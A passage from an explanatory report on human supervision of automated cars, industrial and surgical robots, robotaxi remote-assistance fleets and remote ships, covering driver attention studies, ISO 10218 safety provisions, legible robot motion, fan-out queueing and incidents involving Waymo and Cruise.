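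Paying someone to supervise a machine that usually works does not remove the reasons people stop watching it. But an employer, unlike a carmaker, can limit shifts, ban phones from the car, add a second person and review recordings. The Tempe crash is weak evidence against these measures, because Uber either did not use them or did not enforce them. It is stronger evidence that a camera achieves little if nobody acts on what it records.

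### Do alerts change how people behave?

Drivers often respond to an individual alert, but neither the San Antonio driver nor the Philadelphia driver stayed attentive for long enough. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before the crash, and the records show her eyes were on the road three seconds after the alert.

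Studies of everyday driving suggest that the problem is common. The NTSB cites several in which drivers used phones and screens more under partial automation than when driving by hand, and looked away from the road for longer at a time. In one study, drivers did more non-driving tasks with the newer of two versions of a manufacturer's system, because it could steer for longer without interruption. This is consistent with Endsley's argument that more reliable automation leaves people less ready to take over.

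In another study, by Mueller and colleagues, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. At 60 mph, that is about one every three minutes. Warnings should have become rare if they had taught drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers may instead learn to touch the wheel when warned and otherwise keep their hands off it. The average is not enough to tell which happened, because it does not show how the rate changed over time, and a system can also warn a driver who is holding the wheel too lightly for it to detect.

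Drivers' beliefs about the car also matter. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, between 12% and 52%, depending on the system, were comfortable treating partial automation as self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who want to use their phones may choose to believe the car can drive itself.

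An experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018 provides the clearest evidence that attention to the road is not enough. They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the automated car approached a stationary car or a large bag and did not act to avoid it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

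These drivers perceived the object but got the projection wrong, because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera would have classed them as attentive because their eyes were on the hazard. The experiment took place on a test track, where the objects were harmless and participants may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe, so more of them might have braked on a real road. But it does show that monitoring can keep people's eyes on the road without making them ready to act.

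### Eyes on the road

Regulators have so far mostly required what a car can measure. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is disengaged, using signs such as hand position and gaze direction. If the driver does not respond to a request to re-engage, the warnings must escalate, and the car must eventually stop. Drivers who repeatedly ignore the requests can lose use of the system for the rest of the trip.

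The threat of losing the system gives drivers a reason to respond before the warnings escalate, which a chime alone does not. It could also encourage them to glance at the road just enough for the camera to keep the system running. The outcome depends largely on what counts as looking at the road, so a regulation that leaves too much of that definition to manufacturers could allow a timer like Ford's.

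Signals from the body could add to what a camera detects and might help recognise states such as sleepiness. The NTSB has repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Detecting alcohol is a narrower task than measuring awareness, because alcohol leaves chemical traces that a sensor can look for and understanding does not. The bodily recordings that Smith, Endsley and Clark tested gave some indication of overall awareness but could not predict whether people understood the situation.

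A car could instead compare the driver's gaze with the hazards around the car. If a pedestrian is stepping into the road and the driver has not looked that way, a warning is justified. If the driver has looked but has not moved a hand or foot, the car could warn them that it may not brake. That second warning would suit the drivers in Victor's experiment better than a reminder to watch the road.

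However, the comparison works only for hazards the car has detected, and a supervisor is needed most when the car has missed one. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact. Until then, software that compared the driver's gaze with known hazards could not have checked whether she had seen it.

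## What changes when the machine is a robot working near people?

A driver who supervises a partly automated car sits inside it and has a brake pedal. The person directing a robot may be in another building, and the people closest to the robot may have no control over it. The people involved fall into three roles. The operator directs the robot, the co-worker shares its space as part of a job, and the bystander happens to be nearby, with no training or controls.

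| | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Where the robot is, what surrounds it, which mode it is in and whether its sensors work | Give it a new goal, drive it by hand or stop it |
| **Co-worker** | Where it will move next, and what could start it moving | Keep clear, follow the safety procedure or press a stop button |
| **Bystander** | Which way it is going, and whether it will give way | Wait or step aside |

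An operator can become a co-worker within a minute by walking into a robot's enclosure to free a jammed part, and may then no longer be the only one who can start the robot. If the factory trains this person only as an operator, the training omits the more dangerous part of the job, which is working close to the robot.

### Operators who cannot see the robot

David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley (2000) tested different levels of automation on a simulated telerobot (a robot that a person operates from a distance) that handled nuclear material. Participants worked with it both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Higher levels of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people recovered better from failures at lower levels. This pattern matches the lumberjack effect, although a simulation leaves out much of what makes real robots hard to operate.

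In the field, an operator often has trouble working out where the robot is. Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues recorded five operators driving robots by remote control during a 16-hour disaster-response drill. The operators spent more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than steering it. The robots stood still for 49% of the time, and about half of what the operators said was about perceiving or understanding the situation. The researchers had not yet matched the statements to the robots' movements, so these two figures do not prove that operators stopped in order to look around. The operators also asked teammates at the site for information that the robot's camera did not give them.

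These operators controlled the robot's movements, so automation had not put them out of the loop. They had poor awareness because they saw the site through a narrow camera view from near the ground. A person who walks into a room knows which way they have turned and can hear what is behind them, but a remote operator has to work this out from a picture.

Automation can make the problem worse. In *Where am I?*, Yanco and Drury (2004) tested operators of a search-and-rescue robot and found that the operators spent 30% of their time solely on acquiring awareness. The operators knew less about the space behind the robot than in front of it or at its sides. They also had trouble maintaining awareness when the robot was in autonomous mode. One plausible reason is that operators who steer can keep track of the robot's position partly from their own commands, an advantage like the one Kessel and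 Wickens found.

Holly Yanco and Jill Drury also watched teams compete in a mock disaster zone, where operators searched for mannequin victims and lost points for hitting them or obstacles. *Rescuing Interfaces* reports that in 2002 one operator drove for several minutes with the robot's camera off-centre and nothing on the display to show it. When the camera is turned to one side, the operator may see a clear view even though the robot's path is blocked. By the next year's competition, the team had added indicators for the camera's direction and zoom.

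From 2003 on, the researchers linked every incident, such as a collision, to a loss of awareness of the robot's status, location or activities. This is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection about circular explanations. The off-centre camera is better evidence, because the researchers could compare its actual direction with what the display showed.

The same robot had four main driving modes, which the operator chose with buttons on a touch screen before steering with a joystick.

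- **Autonomous:** the robot drives itself.
- **Shared:** the operator indicates a direction, and the robot navigates and avoids obstacles.
- **Safe:** the operator drives, but the robot refuses to run into obstacles.
- **Teleoperation:** the operator is responsible for everything.

If an operator pushes the joystick towards a wall, the robot stops in safe mode but hits the wall in teleoperation, as with the robotic wheelchair described earlier. Yanco and Drury do not report that such a collision happened.

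A better display helps with some of these problems, but no single display solves them all. Eight rescue specialists tried two designs, one dominated by a map and the other by video. They were more aware of the robot's location and status with the map design, and more aware of its surroundings and activities with the video design. The operators in Yanco and Drury's 2004 study did not use the automatic maps at all, so a map helps only if people find it worth looking at. Designers should find out what operators most often get wrong before deciding which display to enlarge.

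### Taking back a surgical instrument

Surgeons who use a robot normally sit at a console a few metres from the patient and control every movement of the instruments. Researchers are now automating parts of operations. In 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues reported that a robot had completed the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders they tried, without anyone intervening. The gallbladders came from dead animals. One part of the software chose the next step and expressed it as a short instruction in words, such as to correct an arm's position, and another part turned the instruction into movement.

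Instructions in words could help a supervising surgeon, who can read what the robot is about to do and object before it acts. But the surgeon cannot tell from the instructions alone whether the robot has identified the right duct, because a wrong plan may be as easy to read as a right one.

The experiment provides no evidence about how well a surgeon would resume the operation, because nobody had to. Eight successes in a row are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. A surgeon who takes over in the middle of the stage would need to know which clips are in place and how hard each instrument is pulling on the tissue. The hand controls may also no longer line up with the instruments, so the surgeon might have to readjust, like the drivers who took back a car whose steering had changed. A useful test would interrupt the robot at an unexpected point, ask the surgeon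 about the state of the operation, and measure how they continue.

### The robot that was only waiting

People working near a robot can get hurt when they mistake a pause for a stop. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the official US records of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Robots fixed in one place were involved in 83% of the deaths, and many of the workers struck were there for maintenance.

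These figures show that deaths are rare but not how risky the work is, because the records omit how many hours people spent near robots. They also do not show how many of the workers thought the robot had stopped for good, which an investigator can learn only by reconstructing an accident.

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at a car-parts factory run by Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, a 20-year-old worker and three colleagues entered a robot's station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. OSHA found that the company had not used the procedures that prevent machinery from starting up while people service it. In 2020, the company pleaded guilty to a federal charge over her death.

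A robot can stand still for several reasons, and they may look the same from a metre away.

| Why the robot is still | What makes it move again |
|---|---|
| It has finished its program | A person starts the program |
| Its program is waiting for a part or a signal | The part or signal arrives, without any command from a person |
| A safety device has stopped it because a gate is open | In a well-designed cell, a person closes the gate and then resets the system |
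| A worker has cut the power and locked the switch | The worker removes the lock and restores the power |

In the second case, the program is still running. If a sensor fails to detect a part, the robot may wait indefinitely. A worker who wipes the sensor or pushes the part into place can supply the missing signal and start the robot while still within its reach. OSHA's account fits this sequence but does not establish what the workers in Alabama believed or which signal restarted the robot.

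This is an automation surprise, though the robot may be working exactly as its programmer intended. Watching it more carefully would not help much, because a waiting robot gives no visible sign that it is about to move. The co-worker needs to know what the robot is waiting for or, better, to make sure no signal can start it.

### Modes, restarts and stops in ISO 10218

In 2025, ISO published a new edition of the main international safety standard for industrial robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) applies to the robot itself and addresses this problem in separate clauses on unexpected start-up, modes, restarting, and three kinds of stop. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) applies to the complete installation around the robot, including fences, sensors and other machines.

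Modes determine who can move the robot and how fast. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, describes a mode selector that people can lock in each position, for example with a removable key. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode. A technician who sets the robot to manual and takes the key into the enclosure can prevent a colleague from switching it back to automatic. Access codes can replace the key, but a code that several people know does not give the technician the same protection.

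The standard also limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second in its reduced-speed setting, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by the robot safety specialist Matthias Umbreit. At that speed, a robot half a metre from a person would take two seconds to reach them, compared with half a second at one metre a second.

A restart interlock keeps a stopped robot from starting again until somebody resets the system, so removing the cause of the stop, such as by closing the gate, is not enough. This would prevent the robot from starting when someone clears a fault, provided that the fault or the open gate had triggered a safety stop. The protection also depends on the person who resets the system checking that nobody is still inside the enclosure. In a large installation, the reset button has to be where that person can see the whole enclosure.

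The three stops serve different purposes.

- **Emergency stop:** a person presses a button, and all hazardous machine functions cease.
- **Protective stop:** a safety device, such as a gate switch or a scanner, stops the hazardous functions it is meant to control.
- **Normal stop:** a person ends work safely, for example at the end of a shift, without the robot dropping its load.

Umbreit explains that the normal stop is meant partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers have only one dependable way to stop a robot, they will use it for routine pauses too. By default, the standard also requires the protective stop to be more reliable than the emergency stop. This makes sense if protective devices are meant to prevent most accidents and the emergency stop is a backup for someone who notices that those devices have failed.

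Part 2 also covers monitored standstill, in which a robot keeps its power but safety equipment checks that it does not move. A worker can then load a part without a full shutdown. To the worker, this looks just like a robot waiting for a signal, so the robot would need an indicator to show which state it is in. Part 1 has a clause on status indicators, but a lamp helps only people who know what its colours mean.

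Manufacturers in Europe have a new reason to follow the standard. Since 7 September 2026, when the EU listed both parts in its Official Journal, regulators have presumed that a robot built to the standard meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. But factories can still fail to use the protections it describes. When the worker in Alabama died, American rules already required employers to isolate machinery during servicing.

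The standard mostly does not cover bystanders. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, and ANSI lists surgical and healthcare robots among its exclusions. Designers of a pavement robot cannot rely on fences, keys or training, so people have to be able to tell from the robot itself what it will do next.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early. These properties can conflict, because the most expected route to an object may reveal little about which object the robot is heading for.

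Suppose a robot has to reach for the right-hand cup of two. Both cups are 60 centimetres ahead of its hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The hand could move in a straight line, or it could move 15 centimetres to the right over the first 20 centimetres forward and then go straight to the cup. The second route is about 4.5 centimetres longer.

Dragan and colleagues modelled an observer who compares how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal. In a simplified version, the observer begins with no preference and considers a cup half as likely for every two centimetres of extra detour that it implies. The odds in favour of the right cup are then:

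P(right) / P(left) = 2^((*d*ₗ − *d*ᵣ)/2)

Here *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ are the remaining distances, in centimetres, to the left and right cups. The distance already travelled cancels because it is the same for both cups, and the direct distance from the start cancels because the cups are equally far from it.

| Distance forward | Probability of the right cup, straight route | Probability of the right cup, curved route |
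|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 56% | 73% |
| 20 cm | 64% | 92% |
| 40 cm | 88% | 97% |

After 20 centimetres, a co-worker watching the straight route would still be unsure, while one watching the curve could already reach for the left cup. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual way of combining such probabilities into a legibility score:

Legibility = ∫ P(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

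P(*t*) is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal at time *t*, and *f*(*t*) gives more weight to early moments. If the three rows of the table have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight route scores about 64% and the curved route 83%.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested the idea with people who watched videos in which a dot, a robot or a person moved toward one of two targets. Viewers stopped each video when they thought they knew the target. They scored better on a combined measure of speed and accuracy when the movement was designed to be legible. The result supports the distinction, but the viewers had nothing else to do and were not in the robot's way.

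Working with a robot is a harder test, because the person has to act on the guess. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably. Functional motion, which is planned without regard to the observer, could harm coordination and make the team less efficient. Legibility should stop helping if the worker already knows which object comes next, because the robot's detour then adds time but no new information.

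A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. If its hand swung half a metre to the right before turning towards the cup, an observer might conclude that it was reaching for something else or had broken down. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a movement can depart from what people expect. Study participants were better at inferring the robot's goal within this limit, but beyond it they found the movement confusing and became less confident.

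Legible motion can also help the operator. Someone who sees early that a robot is reaching for the wrong object can correct it before it gets there. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier work had found that legible motion can lead people to give more informative feedback, but its effect on the quality of their corrections had largely not been studied.

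### Robots that learn how to move

In the early studies, designers specified how to score movements and had a computer search for the most legible one. Many newer robots learn movements from examples instead. A diffusion model, for instance, starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Researchers can steer this process towards legible movements, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* presents a method meant to let them adjust how legible the movements are.

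How much a robot should exaggerate its movements depends on the scene. If the two cups in the example stood a metre apart, the simplified observer would assign the correct cup a probability above 99% after the robot had travelled 20 centimetres along the straight route, so a curve would only waste time. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and for relying on a hand-tuned setting. It argues for building legibility into the learned movement in a way that accounts for the environment.

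Legible motion shows people a robot's goal, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements may not represent a single goal for the designer to make visible. The robot may also switch objects halfway through a movement. An early, clear movement towards the first object would then mislead the co-worker more than a vague one.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) notes that people read the movements of robots with many joints as expressive, whether or not anyone intended it, and that these cues can mislead when the robot does two things at once. A humanoid that turns its upper body to put down a box while walking straight ahead could seem about to turn. People may also judge what it has noticed by where its head points, even if its cameras cover a much wider area. These risks are plausible, but Cohen and colleagues tested a four-legged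 robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, rather than a humanoid.

In one study, 210 people watched short videos of the robot Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person saw ten clips and chose what the robot would do next from six answers, including "other". The robot signalled with its posture and limbs or with a display mounted on it.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
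|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning into a turn | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

Without a signal, viewers did slightly worse than random guessing among the six answers, yet rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled the share of correct answers but lowered confidence to about 4.2, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a bystander understands a robot.

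The success of words is weak evidence that they would work on a street. The display read "turning left" and one of the answers was "turn left", so participants needed to do little more than read to answer correctly. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos. On a street, a pedestrian may be behind the robot, speak another language or fail to hear it over the traffic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that tests using online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work.

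Combining signals did not make people's predictions more accurate than words alone did. Contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left, reduced trust only slightly, and people were no less confident than when they had no signal at all. If a fault made the display disagree with the robot's movement, people might not become much more careful. A robot that announces its turns should therefore base the announcement on the same plan that controls its legs, and withdraw it when the plan changes.

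### Where the comparison with cockpits breaks down

Pilots train for months, practise emergencies in simulators and work from shared procedures, whereas a bystander gets no training. Aviation's lessons about training therefore help factory workers and professional operators but hardly help a pedestrian. Its lessons about design, such as making different commands look different and mode changes obvious, carry over better because they do not depend on training.

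The time people have to react also varies more around robots than in a cockpit. The Strasbourg crew had roughly three quarters of a minute to notice their descent rate. A co-worker half a metre from a fast robot arm may have half a second, and drivers in the BMW simulator needed three times as long to put their hands on the wheel. A person that close to the arm can't react quickly enough to serve as the safeguard, however good the display is.

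The robot itself has to keep a safe distance from people. In speed and separation monitoring, one of the methods that ISO 10218 covers, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before it can reach them. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot's hand approaches at one metre a second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds, the person covers 80 centimetres in that time and the robot's hand covers 30. So the system must act while they are still more than 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

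At the other extreme, the operator of a rescue robot that has stopped in rubble can often study the pictures for several minutes before moving it. A slow takeover may then do little harm, unless a survivor is running out of time or the building is unstable. The research on takeover times matters less for this operator than the research on awareness.

A robot can injure a person through physical contact even when the rest of its task is going well. This has no close equivalent in a cockpit, where a mistake by the automation reaches the crew through the aircraft's flight path. ISO 10218 allows some robots to touch people and sets limits on force and pressure. Umbreit's article distinguishes between a robot that pushes a person, who can move away, and one that traps a hand against something. In the second case, stopping the robot may keep the hand trapped. Part 1 of the standard includes a clause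 on moving a robot without drive power, which a colleague may need to do to free someone.

For a fixed robot arm with working brakes, stopping is usually the safest response to confusion, an advantage over an aircraft, which can't stop in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for systems that can stop safely. But stopping becomes less safe as robots take on other work. A humanoid that loses power while standing may fall on the person next to it, and a surgical robot that freezes with an instrument under tension may tear tissue when the patient moves. A delivery robot that stops because it can't interpret a crossing may be standing in the road.

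## Can a few people supervise many robots from a distance?

A delivery robot that gets stuck in the road needs a person's help, but a company would save little by using robots if it paid a separate person to stand by for each one. Companies therefore want one person to look after many robots from a distance. The number of robots one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out.

### Neglect time and interaction time

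In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall at Brigham Young University developed a simple estimate of fan-out based on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works well unattended, and interaction time is how long one intervention takes.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help takes up one minute in every ten of its supervisor's time. One person can therefore help (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 such robots in turn.

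This assumes that the supervisor can start helping immediately. Someone who has just helped another robot must first find out where this one is, what it was doing and why it needs help. If that takes a minute, each intervention lasts two minutes, and the fan-out falls to (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5. To get back to ten robots, engineers would have to double the neglect time to 18 minutes or design a display that eliminates the extra minute.

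The formula also assumes that the supervisor can work without a break and never loses track. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* describes an experiment in which people supervised simulated missiles that flew themselves and needed only high-level instructions. Participants performed worse and had poorer situation awareness with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the pace was slow or fast. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. These results show that people can become overloaded even when they do no steering. However, Cummings and colleagues warn that the results are narrow, and 16 is not a general limit because the limit depends on how often each vehicle needs attention.

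### Ten calls at once

In the example, one supervisor can handle ten robots only if they call for help one at a time. The table shows what happens if all ten stop at once.

| | 1 minute per robot | 2 minutes per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest wait | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| First robot needs help again | After 10 minutes | After 11 minutes |
| Supervisor finishes the first round | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
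| Share of time each robot works from then on | 90% | 45% |

With one-minute interventions, the supervisor finishes helping the tenth robot just as the first needs help again, and no robot has to wait after that. With two-minute interventions, the queue never clears, and each robot repeatedly works for 9 minutes, waits for 9 and gets help for 2.

Robots also have to wait when they call independently of each other. If the 9 minutes and the 1 minute are averages and the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about two minutes for ten robots, even though the supervisor is idle 17% of the time. A company that needs quick answers must therefore give each person fewer robots than the formula allows.

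Several supervisors can share one queue, so that whoever is free takes the next call. This evens out random peaks, but it helps much less when a single event makes all the robots call at once.

### What remote workers can do

Driverless taxis are the largest test of these ideas so far. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about the people who support their vehicles from a distance. Most described remote assistance, in which people give advice or confirmation to a robot that keeps control of its own motion. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its staff can only give information and advice, and that a lorry that gets no answer pulls off the road by itself. The letters from five of the companies show how the limits differ.

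| Company | Usual help | Direct control of the vehicle's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggesting driving choices, or approving ones outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Zoox | Assessing the scene or suggesting a path | None |
| Waymo | Answering questions or suggesting a path | Can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training |
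| Tesla | Advice, a new path or a short, slow nudge | Can drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |

According to Waymo's letter, the company's agents do not watch the cars. When a car is in an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool, and a free agent with the right certification answers it. This takes seconds on average, and the agent then returns to the pool. The car can reject the advice, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.

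Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If every car were on the road, each could have at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour. The actual fan-out is different, because some cars are parked and agents also do jobs such as checking whether a car is clean. Waymo withheld the ratio of agents to cars in service. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without this figure, outsiders cannot estimate neglect time or tell how close a company is to overloading its staff.

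An agent in a shared pool starts every request out of the loop. A driver who has been reading at least knows which road they are on, but the agent has never seen the street. The agent goes through most of the steps of a takeover, except finding the controls, and must do so quickly if other cars are waiting.

The senator's report focuses more on transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way, depending on the company. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters for Tesla's direct remote control, but less for remote advice, because the car still brakes and steers around hazards by itself and the agent needs much longer than 300 milliseconds to understand the scene.

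### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

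| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals go dark. For several hours, the cars have no notable trouble with them. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to bring cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer. Some cars stand waiting at dark junctions. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service. |

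The cars could cross dark signals most of the time, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and the requests created a backlog when so many signals failed at once.

The fan-out formula shows how quickly this can happen. If a car usually drives for an hour before it needs half a minute of help, one agent can serve 121 cars. If dark traffic signals make each car request help every five minutes, the same agent can serve only 11. These times are hypothetical, but any event that shortens the neglect time of a whole fleet reduces the number of cars each agent can serve, and a company cannot train new agents within a few hours.

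Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops, because there were only 829 cars. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the number of stops does not show how many junctions its cars blocked.

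At least three cars still directly hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, an official says city dispatchers trying to clear the streets called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold.

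Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, since the rule that made a car ask and then wait was part of its software. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the company may also have prioritized its requests badly. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that is still blocked by the one in front. It would be better to start with the car whose departure would free the most others, or with one blocking an ambulance.

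Smith also questions whether a car belongs at Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not. A Level 4 car is supposed to deal with its own failures, so he argues that Level 3 may be the better description of a car that can leave the lane only after a person replies. Missy Cummings, who ran the missile experiment, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

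Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Zoox's letter describes a more general safeguard, in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of robotaxis available when necessary. This could help with overload from any cause, including an unforeseen one, if the company acts before the queue grows.

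### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote workers can also make mistakes when they are not overloaded. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

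The senator's office argues that this case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified. A car can refuse to follow a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its software could not determine the answer. In this case, asking for help made the outcome worse, because the car was already correctly waiting.

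The office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. The agent probably had a licence, because the Waymo staff without American licences work in the Philippines and this agent did not. The usual delay from Waymo's American centres, about 150 milliseconds, is too short to explain the answer, though the connection may have been worse that morning. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

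The wording of the question may matter too. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, so a "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking two separate questions would show what the agent got wrong. Waymo could also require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, since a needless wait would do little harm.

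### What Cruise's remote staff knew

A remote worker may also have too little information to give the right answer. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, reconstructed what Cruise's staff learned and when.

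| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The car hits the pedestrian, stops, and then drags her. |
| 9:32 p.m. | The remote assistance centre receives a 14-second video that shows the collision but not the dragging. |
| 9:33 p.m. | Contractors at the centre classify the event as a minor collision. |
| Early next morning | Cruise staff circulate a longer video that shows the dragging. |

No remote worker could have prevented the dragging by answering a request, because the car covered the 20 feet within seconds and without needing remote approval. But the staff could have recognised much sooner that the woman was trapped underneath. Some had heard the impact and noticed the car pulling over, but the video sent to the centre ended too early to show the car dragging her. A clip meant to explain a crash should therefore continue until the vehicle's final stop.

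Waymo says in its letter that its cars, too, are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. Pulling over keeps a damaged car from blocking traffic but is dangerous if someone may be under the wheels. In a later case, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, braked and stayed in its lane. The student got up and walked to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the side of the road, according to the NTSB. Waiting was safer here because it gave somebody time to find out where the student was before the car moved again.

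### Ships with nobody on the bridge

The operator of a remote ship usually has more time. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, will meet in 12 minutes. But large ships turn and stop slowly, so the operator has to decide well before then.

The International Maritime Organization distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with some automated processes, a remotely controlled ship with a crew on board, a remotely controlled ship with no crew, and a fully autonomous ship. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, point out that people on shore monitor ships even at the highest degree. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers, from remote supervision. Supervisors either follow the navigation and decide for themselves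 when to take over, or stand by until the ship signals that they need to.

The standby operator's job resembles that of a Waymo agent, except that the operator may have to steer the ship rather than answer a question. The ship then depends on a person who has not been following events and on a radio link that must keep working. A crew on board can act if the link fails, but they and the operator must always know which of them has control, because otherwise each may assume that the other is steering.

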